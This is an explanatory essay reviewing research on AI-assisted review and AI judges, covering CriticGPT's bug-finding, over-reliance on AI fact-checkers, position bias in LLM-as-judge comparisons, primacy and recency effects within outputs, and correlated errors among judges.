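McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this idea on code at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote suspicious passages and explain what was wrong with them. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew which bugs a good review should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did.

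CriticGPT also reported some bugs that didn't exist and others that were trivial. Longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them and less often added their own. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. They also wrote more complete reviews than people working without help.

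McAleese and colleagues tested an old model, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The researchers also measured the quality of reviews, not of holistic scores. A rater who sees a list of errors still has to decide how much each one matters, and a minor fault may become the most memorable part of a report once a model has highlighted it.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how help affected people's judgments of whether single sentences from AI responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were correct more often, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

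The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the 280 difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations from sources worked best, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%. That implies people were right about roughly 85% of the difficult sentences. When the help also included the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much.

As people gained practice, the benefit faded until the quotations no longer helped and the displays that pushed people towards a verdict made them less accurate. Testing an assistant only on new raters could therefore overstate how much it helps.

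Over-reliance of this kind resembles anchoring. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. Asking for the human judgment first avoids this, but then the rater has to read without help. The essay recommends that experts decide in advance which facts an answer should contain and have a model search for them. A fact then counts the same on page 2 as on page 20. Because this method checks only for facts, someone would have to judge the report's coherence separately.

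### AI judges and the order of outputs

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and if each item is sent in a separate request, earlier items can't affect its score. But it can still show position bias when it compares two outputs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four AI judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and swapping the two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of forced choices. The researchers measured this after making the summaries nearly equal in length, which had reduced the longer summary's share of wins in decided comparisons from 74% to 57%.

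The direction of the bias depended mostly on where the article appeared. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was shown first, even after the order was swapped, for 52% of pairs, and whichever was shown second for 1%. With the article below the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so a developer can't correct for the bias by assuming that a judge always prefers the first or the second output.

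The researchers also tried having the judges compare summaries on separate criteria, write an analysis first, and answer "Equal" if they saw no difference. The table shows how often swapping the summaries changed the answer when the article came first.

| Judge | One overall choice | Separate criteria | Separate criteria, with analysis and "Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% |
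| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% |

Separating the criteria made position bias worse for three of the four judges, so rubric users who do this to reduce the halo effect may strengthen position bias. Adding both the analysis and the "Equal" option reduced the changes by 44% to 65% across the two layouts. Offering "Equal" on the overall choice, with no other modification, increased them in six of eight cases.

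Much of the improvement came from judges answering "Equal" instead of choosing a winner. With all the changes in place, they answered "Equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. The summaries may have been about equally good, but the researchers had no human ratings to check this. Even with the changes, judges often switched answers between orders when deciding which summary was more informative (a median of 43%), but rarely when judging fluency (4%).

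Position bias also occurs in other tasks, and its direction varies. Lech Mazur (April 2026) reported that language models comparing stories chose the one they saw first 63% of the time on average, and that GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to position than any other model tested. Padolsey tested earlier models and found that they preferred the second response about 61% of the time. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias made them favour the second response even more.

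A judge's accuracy can stay the same despite these reversals if it gains as many correct choices as it loses. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers in each pair, the accuracy of three judges changed by no more than two percentage points, but the judges may still have reversed many of their choices.

### When swapping gives a false tie

A project can easily run every comparison in both orders with an AI judge. But if the judge picks the first option both times, this shows only that position outweighed any difference in quality. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) show in *Fragile Preferences* that the judge may still have an underlying preference between the two options.

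In their example, a model scores option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It picks A when A is first (5.2 against 5.1) and B when B is first (5.3 against 5), which looks like a tie. The researchers then add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's score. The model now picks A 62.5% of the time when A is first, and B 87.5% of the time when B is first. Across both orders it picks B 62.5% of the time, which reveals its preference for B.

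A language model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. At the lowest temperature, three older models choosing wall colours for a child's room picked the same position at least 98% of the time. At a higher temperature, repeating the questions revealed a significant preference in eight of 12 tests. The models generally favoured the first option when all the options were good and a later one when they were poor. A correction for this bias based on good outputs could therefore fail on bad ones.

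### Order within a single output

For long reports, the more important question is whether AI judges weigh the parts of an output as people do. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested this directly, though only for advertisements, by having people and AI judges compare responses with an ad in different places. When the ad had no label, responses with the ad at the end received 0.281 of people's overall preference and 0.688 of Claude Opus 4.6's. When the ad was labelled, the figures were 0.364 and 0.846. Nearly all the leading models tested favoured an ad at the end over any other placement.

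An ad interrupts less at the end, so preferring it there isn't necessarily an error. The peak-end rule would predict the opposite preference for a reader who dislikes ads. But a developer who used these judges in place of people would train a model to put ads where people like them less.

Evidence can also have more influence when it comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this by moving one strong piece of evidence to different places in an otherwise identical text. For the most affected model in one group, putting the evidence first had enough effect to raise a 50% belief to about 56%. That model was otherwise good at estimating probabilities, so a judge can be accurate on average and still show a primacy effect. In two pairs of models, letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect by about half the size of that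 shift.

The design of language models may contribute to this. MIT News explains that many models use a causal mask, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. The opening can therefore affect how a model processes everything that follows, but not the other way round.

*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* found that models make least use of information in the middle of an input until the input fills about half of the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. In longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning fades and models do better with information near the end. An AI judge could therefore miss an error on page 12 because of its position in the input, whereas a human rater might miss the same error by skimming.

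Cekinmez and colleagues tested whether language models, like people, show different order effects when they judge evidence as it arrives and when they judge it all at the end. Many models showed biases in the opposite direction from people's. A project might ask for a single score at the end to avoid the recency effect that people showed in the criminal-case experiments, but it can't assume that the same instruction will help an AI judge.

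Cekinmez and colleagues also found larger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors. Better models may still make better judges overall, but developers can't count on general progress in models to remove these biases.

### A different set of biases

AI judges avoid some human order effects but have others. They don't get tired, and separate requests prevent carry-over, but they can still favour an output because of its position or give a fact more weight because of where it appears in the text. These biases are often stronger than those measured in humans. In *PRISM-X*, being in the last panel raised a chatbot's chance of winning by only about four percentage points, while several AI judges reversed a third or more of their choices when the order of the outputs was swapped.

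Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human ratings on all seven sets with graded scales. They also examined the most confident errors of Jev, a fast classifier that scores rubrics without writing text. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts in those cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A majority vote would leave most of those errors in place, and a reward model trained on the votes would learn them.

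Human raters are an imperfect check, especially on subjective work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge and three people scored the same work with the same rubrics. Their scores correlated at 0.58 for images but only 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. The low correlations don't show whether the people or the judge scored more accurately.

The main advantage of AI judges may be that they are easy to test. Measuring an ending effect in people takes many raters, because anyone who has read a report once will recognise it the second time. An AI judge can score the same report with the same harmless mistake on page 2, page 10 or page 20, the last page, in separate requests and as many times as necessary. If the score drops more when the mistake is on the last page, the developer knows the size of the bias before using the judge in training.
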